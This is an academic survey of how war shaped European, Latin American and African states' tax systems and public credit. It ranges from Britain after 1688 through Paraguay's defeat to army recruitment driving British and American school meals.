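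### Did lenders notice 1688?

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the settlement of 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. Rates should have fallen soon after the settlement if it had made English promises credible. British rates moved together with Dutch rates, which suggests that conditions common to both countries mattered. Britain also paid interest rates no lower than those of European states whose rulers respected property rights less. In an earlier working paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, which reused North and Weingast's title, Sussman and Yafeh reported that the extra interest lenders charged Britain for risk had risen in the decades after 1688.

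North and Weingast's own list of loans fits this timing. The government paid 8 per cent in 1698, 6.25 per cent in 1707 and 5 per cent in 1721, and did not reach 3 per cent until 1731. The early figures are also poor measures of trust. In the same month as the loan at 14 per cent, the government borrowed £1.2 million at 8 per cent from the subscribers who became the Bank of England. They also received a banking charter, so 8 per cent understates what the loan cost the government.

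But the amount of borrowing is harder to explain without some change in lenders' confidence. The debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years of war, which would normally force a government to pay a much higher interest rate. Lenders may also have trusted Parliament while doubting that the new regime would last. The exiled Stuarts had French support and tried to retake the throne by force as late as 1745, and nobody knew whether a restored Stuart king would honour William's debts. On this reading, the settlement quickly made large loans possible, but loans became cheap only once the regime looked safe.

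The new taxes may have reassured lenders as much as the constitution did. Parliament voted both, so the British case alone cannot separate their effects.

### When money decides wars

North and Weingast explain how one state improved its credit, while Gennaioli and Voth ask why the pressure of war strengthened some states and not others. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, two rulers each decide how much revenue to collect. To collect more, a ruler has to take over tax collection from local nobles and towns and crush or buy off those who object. The cost of doing so rises with the square of the revenue and is higher in a country with deep internal divisions.

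War breaks out with probability θ. If it does, each ruler spends his first year's revenue fighting, and the winner takes both states' revenue in the second year. A ruler with revenue *R*, facing a rival with revenue *R*′, wins with probability

*p* = ½ + λ(*R* − *R*′)

Here λ measures how far money decides wars. The ruler chooses *R* to maximise

(1 − θ) × 2*R* + θ*p*(*R* + *R*′) − *cR*²

where *c* stands for the strength of resistance at home. For two states of equal population, the solution is

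*R* = (1 − ¾θ) / (*c* − θλ)

With no threat of war this reduces to 1/*c*. The threat of war discourages the ruler from building a tax system because he may lose the proceeds, which is why θ appears in the numerator. It also encourages him because revenue helps him win, which is why λ appears in the denominator. When λ is below three-quarters of *c*, the discouragement is stronger, and war makes states weaker.

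In the table's example, the chance of war is 50 per cent and resistance costs the divided state 20 per cent more than the cohesive one. Revenue is 100 for the cohesive state in a world without war.

| What a revenue lead of 10 adds to the chance of winning | Cohesive state's revenue | Divided state's revenue | Cohesive state's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of war | 100 | 83 | n/a |
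| 5 percentage points | 83 | 66 | 59% |
| 8 percentage points | 104 | 78 | 71% |
| 10 percentage points | 125 | 89 | 86% |

In the second row, money matters little, and both rulers let their tax systems shrink. In the third, the cohesive state invests while the divided one gives up part of its revenue because its ruler expects to lose anyway. The threat of war leads both rulers to expand their tax systems only when money matters most. The model can therefore account for both medieval Europe, where constant war left states weak, and the eighteenth century.

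In the model, rulers also have a reason to accept limits on their own power. Guaranteeing local nobles a share of the new revenue gives them less reason to resist centralisation. Such bargains help cohesive countries most, because in a deeply divided country a small concession wins over few opponents. England after 1688 fits this description. Spain was the opposite case. Castile paid heavy taxes and the other kingdoms paid little, and when the king's chief minister Olivares tried to spread the burden during the Thirty Years' War, Catalonia, Portugal and Naples rebelled.

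Gennaioli and Voth used 374 battles fought between 1500 and 1800 to test how much money mattered. Before 1650 the richer side had no clear advantage. By the end of the period its odds of winning were 60 to 70 per cent better than the poorer side's. After 1650, though, the size of the gap in wealth made no clear difference. Battles are also an imperfect measure of success in a period when sieges were common. In the 1670s the soldier Roger Boyle complained of "20 sieges for one battell".

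To test the effect of internal divisions, they counted how many states had existed in 1300 within each country's 1500 borders. Countries with more predecessor states collected less tax per head, and this link was about eight times as strong after 1650 as before. They do not claim to have proved that division caused low taxes.

### Cities and assemblies

Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compiled the central tax revenue of twelve states from 1500 to 1800. They expressed annual revenue per head in days of an unskilled worker's wages. In the first half of the sixteenth century, most states collected less than five days' wages per head. By the end of the eighteenth century, Britain, France, Prussia and Austria each collected between ten and twenty, and the Dutch Republic more than twenty.

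They first looked at war, towns and type of government separately. Each additional war casualty a year per thousand people raised taxes by about two days' wages. But typical differences in the share of people living in towns were associated with tax differences seven to ten times as large as those associated with typical differences in war casualties. Their estimate for war is probably too low, because when a war led every state to copy the same tax reforms, their method attributes the gain to the decade instead of the war. Having an assembly with power over taxes made no significant difference.

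Karaman and Pamuk found that type of government mattered once they considered it together with war and economic structure. Under the pressure of war, states with assemblies raised taxes more successfully if their economies were urban and commercial, while authoritarian states did better if their economies were rural. They argue that assemblies make it easier for the elite to act together. This helped the treasury where the elite were merchants, who tended to support a strong central state, but hindered it where they were landlords, who wanted to keep control of their own peasants. Britain's assembly suited its commercial economy, while Prussia, which was more rural, taxed successfully without one.

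This qualifies North and Weingast's argument. An assembly that could bind the king made his promises to lenders credible, but he had the revenue to keep them only if the assembly was also willing to vote taxes.

### Poland-Lithuania

The nobles of Poland-Lithuania had limited their ruler more severely than the English had. They elected their king, and their assembly, the *sejm*, required unanimity, so a single deputy could block a tax. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 per cent of it by 1780. Russia, Prussia and Austria each kept an army several times the size of Poland's, and in 1772 they took large parts of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three divided what remained.

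Poland tried to reform in its last years, although Gennaioli and Voth treat it as a divided state that fell out of military competition. In May 1791 reformers passed a constitution that abolished the right of a single deputy to veto legislation. Russia, which had long protected the veto because it wanted a weak neighbour, invaded the following year, and the second partition followed. A strong rival can thus make reform more dangerous for a weak state, a possibility that Gennaioli and Voth's model leaves out.

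A comparison with Britain suggests that Poland limited its king's power without having a reliable way to approve and collect taxes. The British Parliament could refuse the king money, but once a majority agreed to a tax, everyone had to pay it, and the Excise had the staff to collect it. The *sejm* could also refuse, but its members could seldom agree on a tax. Karaman and Pamuk's findings point to another difference, which is that Polish landlords lived off estates worked by serfs and had little use for a stronger treasury. Both explanations may be right, and a single case cannot show which mattered more.

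### Whose consent, and whose money

In the eighteenth century, military competition favored states that extracted more revenue, whatever their form of government. It favored taxation by consent where consent raised more revenue, as it did in Britain. Prussia and Austria taxed their subjects without an assembly like Britain's, and they helped partition Poland out of existence, though Polish nobles had far more political freedom than Prussian or Austrian nobles.

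Military pressure in these two centuries usually strengthened rulers rather than forcing them to seek consent. Stuurman (1995), in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, objects to Tilly's claim that rulers who needed money for war had to grant representation. Assemblies were mostly a medieval inheritance, and the great wars of the seventeenth century weakened them in France, Prussia and the Habsburg lands. England was an exception, partly because, as Hintze argued, it had no large army at home. In Stuurman's view, Parliament strengthened the war effort after 1688 rather than the other way round. Tilly's argument that rulers made concessions to taxpayers who resisted may still hold for particular bargains, such as the one William III made with Parliament.

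Most of the cost in Britain fell on people who had not given their consent. Few men could vote, and Parliament consisted largely of landowners. The taxes it set aside to pay lenders were mainly excises and import duties on things that poor households bought, such as beer, candles and coal. Because a labourer spent nearly all he earned, these taxes took a larger share of his income than of a landowner's. At 4 per cent a year, interest on the debt of 1750 would have been about £3.1 million, more than two-fifths of all government spending. Ordinary taxpayers still had some influence. In 1733 the prime minister Robert Walpole withdrew a plan to extend the excise to wine and tobacco after protests across the country.

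British taxpayers got little back from the central government, which in wartime spent most of its money on the army, the navy and the debt. England's poor relief was generous by the standards of the time, but each parish paid for it with a local tax, so it did not draw on Parliament's war budgets.

Britain taxed the rich more directly only when France seemed likely to win. In 1799, when borrowing was no longer enough, it introduced an income tax that exempted anyone who earned less than £60 a year. Parliament abolished the tax in 1816, the year after Waterloo, but kept the duties on beer, soap and candles.

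## Why war built weaker states in Latin America and Africa

Britain ended its wars with France deep in debt but able to collect enough tax to pay the interest. The Latin American republics also fought wars and ran up debts in the following century, yet most of them kept relying on import duties. In Africa, centuries of fighting seldom produced governments that taxed the way European ones did. If the bellicist theory is right about Europe, war built tax administrations there under conditions that Latin America and Africa lacked.

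### Wars paid for at the customs house

*Blood and Debt* (Centeno 1997) sets out the Latin American case against the theory that war builds states. It compares eleven countries from independence, which most of them won from Spain between 1810 and 1830, to the end of the nineteenth century. For much of that time, at least a third of them were at war with a neighbour, a colonial power or their own rebels. Their spending resembled that of European states. In every year of the 1840s for which Centeno has figures, Mexico and Argentina spent at least 85 per cent of their budgets on the army and the debt.

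Customs duties made up about a third of British revenue, but at least two-thirds in Brazil and Chile and often more than nine-tenths in Argentina. Brazil and Chile each raised less than half as much per head as Britain. Even in wartime, Brazil's taxes on wealth and production brought in less than 4 per cent of its ordinary revenue.

Centeno's explanation begins with the easier sources of money open to Latin American governments. A few soldiers in the main ports could collect customs duties, which provoked less protest than other taxes. Peru earned enough from guano, the seabird droppings that European farmers used as fertiliser, to abolish a head tax in 1855. Foreign bankers also lent to these governments, and by 1830 Brazil had borrowed £4.8 million, about four times its yearly revenue. Governments that ran short printed money, and Brazil increased its currency about fivefold between 1864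 and 1870. European governments had also borrowed and printed money in wartime, but they later taxed their subjects to meet the debts. Centeno writes that this never happened in Latin America.

Few of these governments could have taxed much more even if they had tried. Ecuador's treasury had not mastered double-entry bookkeeping by the 1860s. Brazil gave up a census in the early 1850s because people of almost every class suspected it would lead to new taxes or conscription.

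The rich also refused to pay. In 1880, with a Chilean army marching on Lima, Peru's finance minister proposed a small tax on capital to pay the troops, but it failed. He asked for a loan of 10 million soles and got 1 million, mostly from poorer people. Centeno thinks that landowners feared their own peasants and rival factions more than they feared a foreign army, because they would probably keep their estates under a new government. In a later book, also called *Blood and Debt*, he argued that the wars were few and limited. In a review of the book, Stuenkel (2016) notes that no Latin American state disappeared as Poland and Saxony had.

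Centeno argues that war's effect on a state depends on whether the state already has a central authority and an elite that sees it as its protector. England, France and Prussia had both when they went to war, while the Latin American republics had neither.

### Loans in place of taxes

The political scientist Didac Queralt makes a more general argument about foreign money in *War, International Finance, and Fiscal Capacity in the Long Run* (2019). He argues that a government that taxes to pay for a war has to learn who owns what, and often has to share power with the people it taxes, and that both changes can outlast the war. Foreign loans would have the same effect if the borrower had to raise taxes to repay them. Many nineteenth-century borrowers defaulted instead, and their creditors cancelled part of the debt or accepted something other than tax money. Peru, for instance, handed its national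 railways to foreign bondholders. Studying wars around the world since 1816, Queralt found that war strengthened tax systems in the long run when governments paid for it with taxes, and that access to foreign capital weakened this effect.

Another political scientist, Luis Schenoni, doubts that foreign money paid for Latin America's wars. *How War Made the State*, a Broadstreet blog post summarising his 2024 book, covers the region's military disputes from independence to 1913. During these disputes, customs revenue, tariffs and foreign loans either did not change or fell. Governments that had defaulted could not borrow, and enemy navies blockaded their ports. Currencies, however, lost value. Inflation is a tax on everyone who holds money, so rulers were extracting from their own people after all. Coups and civil wars were also twice as likely during international wars.

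Centeno's own evidence partly supports this. He dates the region's absence from foreign credit markets from about 1830 to 1870, and he notes that European blockades in 1827, 1839 and 1846 caused fiscal crises in Argentina. But the markets reopened in time for the largest war, and Brazil borrowed £5 million in 1865. Governments also learn little about collecting other taxes by relying on inflation, which requires a printing press and control of the currency but no knowledge of what anyone owns.

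### Winners and losers

Schenoni's main argument is about what happens after a war, but he also rejects the idea that Latin America's wars were too small to matter. In *Bringing War Back in* (2021), he counts 8 international wars fought by Latin American states between 1820 and 1914 and 11 fought by European states, even though Europe had over five times as many pairs of neighbours that could fight. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average and killed 1.23 per cent of the population, compared with 6 months and 0.29 per cent for the European wars.

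In his account, war lets politicians in the capital raise taxes and enlarge the army over the objections of provincial landowners, churchmen and warlords. Victory makes those opponents look like traitors, and the new institutions stay. If the war is lost, the politicians are discredited, and their opponents take over and dismantle the new institutions. European states that lost wars often disappeared, so nobody could observe the effects of defeat for long, but the losing states in Latin America survived.

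He tested the argument on 18 countries from 1865 to 1913 with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how countries changed after losing a war with how the others changed over the same years. He measured the state's reach by miles of railway and its extraction by government revenue per head.

| Comparison | Railway network after defeat | Revenue per head after defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing only for fixed differences between countries and for common shocks | 1,719 miles shorter | 41% lower |
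| Adding exports, army size, schooling and other controls | 391 miles shorter | 17% lower |
| Starting from the previous year's level (a lower bound) | 12 miles shorter | 2% lower |

The percentages are calculated from his coefficients. The article gives the first two as 70 and 20 per cent, which is how much more an undefeated state collected than a defeated one. The 2 per cent is the effect in a single year. In that model, 87 per cent of any change in revenue carries over to the next year, so the loss would build up to about 16 per cent, close to the figure in the row above. For scale, the average country had 2,025 miles of railway in 1900.

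Only six of the countries lost a war, and one of them, Ecuador, lost before the data series begins, so one or two unusual cases could account for the result. The design also assumes that luck decided the wars. Schenoni found no significant differences between winners and losers before the wars, but with so few countries the test could easily have missed a real difference.

His clearest comparison is between Chile and Peru, which fought a war that Chile won. In the 1870s Peru's president, Manuel Pardo, introduced compulsory schooling, a college for officials and a national census. When Chile declared war in 1879, Peru taxed income, property and sugar exports. Early defeats then brought a rebel, Nicolás de Piérola, to power. After the war, each of Peru's 18 departments collected its own taxes, and local strongmen regained control. Chile gained the nitrate fields, and its state railway company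 laid 2,000 miles of track in six years.

Centeno and Schenoni reach opposite conclusions about Chile because they measure different things. Nitrate and iodine provided half of Chile's revenue by 1900, so the government grew without confronting the rich, which Centeno counts as weakness. Schenoni counts the railways and the revenue as strength. They also disagree about the facts. Centeno writes that Chile's legislature repeatedly failed to pass a wealth or income tax during the war, while Schenoni writes that Chile introduced an income tax.

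Latin American states fought few wars in the twentieth century, but governments also prepare for wars that never happen. Cameron Thies found in a 2005 article that states in the region with a hostile neighbour collected more tax during that century. This supports the older bellicist view that preparing for war strengthens states, whoever wins.

### Paraguay and the War of the Triple Alliance

Paraguay, which war later ruined, is the strongest case for the bellicist theory in Latin America. It is landlocked, and Argentina and Brazil both threatened it. Its first dictator, José Gaspar Rodríguez de Francia, who ruled until 1840, built a state that did not need foreign money. His successor, Carlos Antonio López, raised taxes, policed the borders and built a foundry that made cannon and railway track. By the middle of the century the state owned about 90 per cent of the land and ran 80 per cent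 of trade, and no landed class was strong enough to refuse the ruler's demands. The state provided an extensive network of public services and had no foreign debt. Centeno estimates that only about 40 per cent of its revenue came from foreign trade.

In December 1864 López's son, Francisco Solano López, declared war on Brazil to stop it from installing a friendly government in Uruguay. A few months later he crossed Argentine territory to reach Uruguay, which brought Argentina into the war. His army of about 40,000 was larger than all the allied forces combined. The allies suffered a heavy defeat at Curupaití in 1866, but they took the river fortress of Humaitá in 1868, and the war ended with López's death in 1870.

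The two sides together lost around 310,000 men in battle, more than in the Crimean War. Historians' estimates of the share of Paraguayans who died range from under a fifth to about two-thirds. Paraguay's army, which had 70,000 men at its height, was left with 2,500, whose pay took a fifth of the national budget. Prominent families formed clubs and sought the backing of the occupying armies. After the occupation ended in 1876, assassins killed the president, a former president and a leading candidate. New laws in 1883 and 1885 put the state's land up for sale, and the two parties that emerged both wanted a minimal state.

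To estimate the effect of defeat, Schenoni built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other Latin American countries that resembled Paraguay before the war. After the war, Paraguay fell well below the mix in both railways and revenue per head. He then repeated the test on each of the other countries as if it had lost, and none showed as large a gap. But the gap reflects everything that happened to Paraguay, not just the effect of defeat on its politics. If the higher estimates of the death toll are right, a shortage of adult men could have kept the state poor for a generation whichever party was in power.

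Argentina and Brazil won the Paraguayan War and fared better than Paraguay despite having worse tax systems. Argentina faced 85 rebellions during the war and borrowed almost £19 million between 1865 and 1876. After the fall of Humaitá, its quarrelling factions accepted a common president, and the national army later abolished the provincial militias. In Brazil, a conservative government replaced a liberal one in 1868, and most liberals gave up their demand for decentralisation.

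López had extracted more from his country than either opponent had from theirs. He lost anyway, probably because Brazil alone had perhaps twenty times as many people. That difference also makes it hard to believe that luck decided this war.

### People instead of land

In Africa the obstacle was distance as well as money. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst begins his argument in *States and Power in Africa* (2000) with population density. *Is Africa Different?* (Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato, 2019) quotes his figures for 1500, which are about 2 people per square kilometre in sub-Saharan Africa, 14 in Europe and 46 in Japan. If a ruler needed 100,000 subjects to support an army, they would all live within about 48 kilometres of him at the European density and within about 126 at the African density. At the speed of an Asante caravan, a tax collector would take three or four days to travel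 the first distance and eight to ten to travel the second.

Land was plentiful in precolonial Africa, so a ruler gained little by seizing more of it, and an overtaxed village could move. Rulers fought mostly to capture people. Raiders returned repeatedly without seeking a final surrender, so fighting did not settle borders or leave the victor with a province to govern. The Atlantic slave trade made war even less useful for building states, because a captive sold at the coast brought in money once and never paid tax. Where captives fetched a high price, rulers also had less reason to keep people productive at home.

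People may also have avoided states on purpose. *Historical Government* (Heldring 2025), a survey of early government around the world, found that communities near states were less likely to become states themselves. Military competition should have had the opposite effect, because a neighbour's army is supposed to force others to organise.

Scholars still dispute how far African history contradicts Tilly. Herbst thought that pre-colonial Africa had seen less war than Europe, which would leave the theory intact. Young (2022) agrees. In *Testing Tilly*, she used data on Europe, Asia and Africa up to 1600 and found that the places with the least conflict most often developed the weakest institutions. But Osafo-Kwaako and Robinson, whose work Dincecco and colleagues cite, found that war and political centralisation were associated worldwide but not in pre-colonial sub-Saharan Africa.

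Herbst gives a different explanation for the period after 1960. Colonial powers had drawn the borders, often without regard to who lived there, and in 1964 the Organisation of African Unity agreed to keep them, in line with a worldwide norm against conquest. A president who controlled only the capital and the port still held his country's seat at the United Nations. He could fund his government from customs duties and had no need to send tax collectors into the interior, because no neighbour was going to annex the land he neglected. In 1979 Tanzania's army took Kampala, the Ugandan capital, and overthrew Idi Amin, but Tanzania kept no Ugandan land. Most threats to governments came from their own officers and rebels.

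### Why civil war is different

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson have modelled why a foreign enemy and a domestic one affect the state so differently. Two groups of equal size share a country, and one of them governs. It decides today whether to build tax offices that will raise revenue tomorrow. With probability *d*, the country will then need defence, and a coin spent on defence is worth *v* to members of both groups. Otherwise the group in power hands out the money. It has to leave a share *s* to the other group, and with probability *q* power will have changed hands by then. In simplified form, a coin of future revenue per head is worth

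*V* = *dv* + (1 − *d*) × 2[(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) + *qs*]

to a member of the group in power today. The 2 appears because each group is half the population. Collecting the coin costs one coin, so the government builds tax offices only if *V* exceeds 1 by enough to cover the cost of building them. Suppose the group out of power gets 10 per cent of the money, and defence, when needed, is worth 2.

| Situation | Value of a coin of future revenue |
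|---|---|
| No foreign threat, 20% chance of losing power | 1.48 |
| No foreign threat, 60% chance of losing power | 0.84 |
| 50% chance of needing defence, 60% chance of losing power | 1.42 |

Besley and Persson call the first case a special-interest state, which builds tax offices so that one group can live off the other's taxes. The second is a weak state, whose government leaves the treasury poor because its enemies will probably inherit it. The third is a common-interest state, where a foreign threat makes both groups want revenue. A civil war raises *q*, and money spent on it protects one half of the country from the other, so in the model there is no general reason for civil war to strengthen taxation.

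Gennaioli and Voth object that wars between 1600 and 1800 were rarely in the common interest. Princes fought for glory, and taxpayers resisted. The objection also applies to Centeno's Peruvian landowners. They expected to keep their estates under the enemy, so a war that threatened their government's territory did not have a large *v* for them.

Dincecco and colleagues used these categories to compare the long-run effects of war. They located 1,654 conflicts between 1400 and 1799, of which 807 were in Europe, 520 in Asia, 229 in sub-Saharan Africa and 98 in North Africa. For each modern country, they calculated the share of years in that period with fighting on its soil. They compared this with the share of income tax in the country's total taxes today, since collecting income tax takes far more administration than collecting customs duties. They also compared it with the share of years from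 1950 to 2000 in which the country had a civil war that killed more than 1,000 people. The regressions controlled for farmland, latitude, early population density and differences between continents.

One study found that outside sub-Saharan Africa, a country with one standard deviation more past conflict had an income-tax share 0.36 standard deviations higher, and no more civil war. In sub-Saharan Africa, the income-tax share was 0.29 standard deviations higher, but civil war was also 1.55 standard deviations higher. The study concludes that past wars left special-interest states in sub-Saharan Africa and common-interest states elsewhere.

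The evidence is stronger for the civil war half of that conclusion. The African tax effect could easily be zero (*p* = 0.25), in which case "weak state" would describe the result just as well. The sources also probably omit many African raids, and the design cannot show why old and new wars occur in the same places. The slave trade, which set neighbours against one another, and colonial borders are plausible reasons.

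### When war builds states

Wars in Europe, Latin America and Africa suggest that four conditions make a war more likely to strengthen the state.

- **A real threat to survival.** The threat has to reach the people with money as well as the ruler. Centeno points out that English and Dutch elites accepted high taxes because they feared Spain and Catholic rule.
- **No easy outside money.** Guano, nitrates, customs duties and defaulted loans all let governments fight without learning to tax. Cutting off foreign credit is not enough if they can print money.
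- **Elites willing to be taxed.** They also need officials able to collect, which Ecuador and Brazil lacked.
- **Victory.** Schenoni has the best evidence for this, but there are exceptions. After losing to Chile, Bolivia's elites became readier to pay for a state that could protect them, and Prussia reformed after Napoleon defeated it.

Paraguay met the first two conditions and had no elite strong enough to resist taxation, but it lost its war. Argentina, Brazil and Chile won theirs while relying on exports and loans, and ended up with stronger central governments that still hardly taxed the rich. Victory seems to have helped governments control their territory, while the other three conditions matter more for whether they learned to tax it.

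A government funded by nitrates or import duties had little need to bargain with taxpayers, and most of the tax burden fell on consumers. The president who made schooling compulsory in Peru was trying to build a stronger state before the war, and the defeat discredited his party.

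## Mass armies and the health, schooling and feeding of recruits, 1800 to 1945

In the 1870s, several European governments made schooling compulsory, some of them with future soldiers in mind. Eighteenth-century rulers had seldom thought of schooling that way. They recruited from the poor or from abroad, and could usually replace a man who was too sickly to serve. This became much harder once armies needed millions of men.

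### Railways and the size of armies

Before railways, food was hard to transport overland, so armies mostly lived off the country they marched through. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue that supply problems limited the size of armies until trains could bring men, shells and food. France first made significant military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859, and the telegraph let generals command the larger forces that followed.

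They collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table gives the averages for years when those powers were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries armies grew roughly in line with population. In the twentieth the average share doubled, and the highest reached 16 per cent.

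Onorato and colleagues looked for jumps in army size after particular dates, allowing for fixed differences between countries. They found none after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. After 1859, wartime forces were about two million larger on average and took an extra 2.1 per cent of the population. After 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely, the share fell back to about its old level.

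The two world wars account for most of the jump, so 1859 may be a proxy for something else that changed before 1914, such as industrial output. But countries with more railway track also mobilised more of their people. Governments that expected war might have built railways to prepare for it, in which case war planning could explain both the track and the mobilisation. The paper's answer to this objection is the economist Dan Bogart's finding that such governments tended to nationalise their railways and then built less new track than countries with private lines.

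Armies of this size needed conscription, a tax taken in labour, because hiring millions of men at market wages would have required ruinous taxes. Prussia adopted universal service in 1813, Austria-Hungary in 1868, Japan in 1873, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. For France, Onorato and colleagues give 1905 rather than Hintze's date of 1872, because the law still let some groups avoid service after 1872.

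Conscription is a tax in kind, and it yields less when the people who owe it are ill. If men of fighting age are a fifth of the population and a third of them are unfit, an army of 1.7 per cent of the population needs about one in eight of the fit men. An army of 10 per cent needs three in four, which leaves only a quarter of them for factories and farms.

### Titmuss's theory

Richard Titmuss, who wrote an official history of Britain's social services in the Second World War, argued in "War and Social Policy", a 1955 lecture reprinted in his *Essays on "the Welfare State"* (1958), that governments' interest in their populations had widened in stages. At first they wanted to know how many men they could call on, and later how many of those men were fit. Since unfit recruits had usually been unhealthy children, governments then began to worry about the health of children and mothers. Finally,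 when bombers could reach the cities, they had to worry about everyone's morale. Titmuss added that people will tolerate the discipline total war demands only if social inequalities are tolerable.

A state needs its citizens' cooperation as well as their bodies. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that elites who had to persuade a conscript population to endure war provided more public goods, took less for themselves and promoted a common national identity. On this account, military competition would encourage welfare spending as a means of waging war.

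### The Boer War and British school meals

Titmuss traced Britain's public health services back to the South African War of 1899 to 1902. Soon after the war, Major-General Sir Frederick Maurice wrote that of every five men who wanted to enlist, only two were still effective soldiers two years later. The government appointed a committee of officials, the Inter-Departmental Committee on Physical Deterioration, to investigate. Maurice's claim can be checked against the papers the committee printed with its *Fitzroy Report* (1904).

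Army doctors examined 679,703 men between 1893 and 1902 and rejected 234,914 of them, or 34.6 per cent. Another 3 per cent enlisted but broke down or left as invalids within two years, bringing the total to 37.6 per cent. Maurice's estimate of 60 per cent also included men whom recruiting sergeants turned away before a medical examination, and nobody had counted these men. For his estimate to fit the official figures, the sergeants would have had to turn away more than a third of all the men who tried to enlist.

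The historian John Burnett gives a rejection rate of 38 per cent for Boer War volunteers and attributes it to weak hearts, poor sight and hearing, and bad teeth. The army's overall rejection rate for the whole ten years, most of them peaceful, was almost exactly the same. But the army's medical director reported that most rejections were for narrow chests, short stature and low weight.

The rejection rate fell from 41.6 per cent in 1896 to 27.4 per cent in 1900, partly because the army had told recruiters in 1897 to stop sending hopeless cases to the doctors. By 1902 it had risen to 30.7 per cent, partly because the army had become stricter about teeth. The Spectator (1904), citing the Inspector-General of Recruiting, gave lower figures, evidently on a different basis, but they also rose, from 16.3 per cent in 1900 to 24.8 per cent in the first nine months of 1903.

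The committee concluded that nobody had shown the nation's health to be getting worse. When trade was good, the army got mainly casual labourers whom no one else would employ, so judging the whole people by army recruits was like judging their morals by criminal statistics. Of 90 Glasgow factory workers who tried to join the army or navy, 85 passed. But the committee took the poor health of the worst-off seriously. The anatomist Daniel Cunningham told it that children did not inherit the damage poverty had done to their parents, so better living conditions could repair that damage in one or two generations.

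Alfred Eichholz, a school inspector, testified that a third of the children at one school in Lambeth, a poor part of London, needed feeding through the winter. He put the number of underfed children in London at 122,000, or 16 per cent of those in elementary school. He calculated this from the £6,100 that charities spent on meals, assuming that every £100 fed 2,000 needy children. The London School Board thought the number was no more than 10,000.

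Nearly every witness wanted the state to make sure schoolchildren were fed, usually because they thought a hungry child could not learn and that forcing one to try was cruel. But the committee wanted charities to supply the food wherever they could, with public money as a last resort, and it called the idea that free meals should accompany free schooling a "somewhat dangerous doctrine".

Parliament went further in 1906, when the Education (Provision of Meals) Act let local authorities spend local taxes on school meals, though it did not oblige them to. A newly elected Labour MP, William Tyson Wilson, introduced the bill, and socialists in Bradford had been campaigning for school meals for years. Parents whose children ate free kept the right to vote, which people on poor relief lost. In 1907 Parliament also required medical inspections of schoolchildren, as the committee had recommended.

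The army's figures explain why officials who had ignored earlier surveys of poverty began to take the problem seriously. They do not fully explain the act, because the committee that examined them recommended weaker measures. Titmuss is probably right that the war started the debate, but Labour determined its outcome.

School meals came too late to help much in the next war, since a child who was ten when the act passed was 22 at the armistice. In 1917 and 1918 British medical boards examined about 2.4 million men and put only 36 per cent in the top grade. Many of the fittest had already joined by then, so this figure too exaggerates how unhealthy the country was.

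### The draft and the American school lunch

Four decades later, the U.S. Congress' *National School Lunch Act* (1946) made it policy to safeguard children's health "as a measure of national security". In October 1941 President Roosevelt had announced that about half of the first two million men called up under the new draft had failed their examinations, some 900,000 of them on physical or mental grounds. Lewis Hershey, who ran the draft, later told Congress that poor nutrition had caused many of the rejections.

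As in Britain, the slogan oversimplified the causes. The largest group in Roosevelt's figures had bad teeth. Another 100,000 or so men failed for lack of education, which school lunches could remedy only indirectly.

The same sentence of the act also commits Congress to encouraging Americans to eat more of the country's farm produce. The law had the Secretary of Agriculture, who ran the programme, divide at least three-quarters of the main food money among the states. During the Depression, the government had already been giving schools surplus crops that farmers could not sell. In *Susan Levine, School Lunch Politics*, Kosar reviews Levine's history of the programme and describes the story she tells as one of politics and the poor policy that politics often produces.

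The timing also counts against a purely military explanation. Congress passed the National School Lunch Act in June 1946, when the United States was sending soldiers home. In the same year Sweden, which had stayed out of both world wars, began to subsidise free school meals. A country could decide to feed its schoolchildren without a list of rejected recruits, although the list may have helped the American act's supporters win votes.

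When Congress extended the school food programmes in 1966, its purpose clause cited the link between good food and children's capacity to develop and learn, and did not mention national security (*42 U.S.C. § 1771. Congressional declaration of purpose*). The older national security wording outlasted the draft, which ended in 1973, and FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 1751. Congressional declaration of policy* shows that it was still law in January 2024.

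### Schools for soldiers or schools for subjects

Schooling is a harder case because schools can serve an army in several ways. Literate soldiers can read orders and maps. Pupils also learn to be punctual, to obey and to see themselves as part of a nation.

Prussia is the usual example of military pressure leading a state to school and protect its children. Frederick the Great ordered compulsory schooling for country children in 1763, months after the Seven Years' War ended, and reformers rebuilt the school system after Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806. In 1828 a general, Heinrich von Horn, reported that the factory districts of the Rhineland could no longer fill their quota of recruits, and he blamed child labour. In 1839 Prussia banned factory work for children under nine and required older children to have some schooling before they could do it. Historians disagree about how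 much Horn's report contributed to the law.

France seems to have reformed its schools in response to military defeat. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies captured a French army and the emperor at Sedan, and many French people attributed the defeat to Prussia's schools. In the early 1880s the minister Jules Ferry made primary school free, compulsory and secular. Schools also drilled boys with dummy rifles. In their slides *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2014) point out that it is hard to tell whether the defeat caused the reforms, because France also became a republic in 1870 and mass schooling is usually attributed to democracy. Ferry's republicans also wanted to get children away from Catholic teachers, who tended to favour a monarchy. Most French children were already in primary school before his laws.

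In *Education and military rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) studied European countries over 150 years and a larger group of countries since 1945. They found that countries facing a military threat invested more in education. Democracies invested less than other states overall, but their investment rose more in response to a threat.

The finding about democracies fits Titmuss's argument about cooperation less well than it first appears. If governments had built schools mainly to win popular consent, democracies should have led. The finding is easier to explain if rulers wanted schools for their own purposes and voters had mixed feelings about paying for them, except when an enemy was near.

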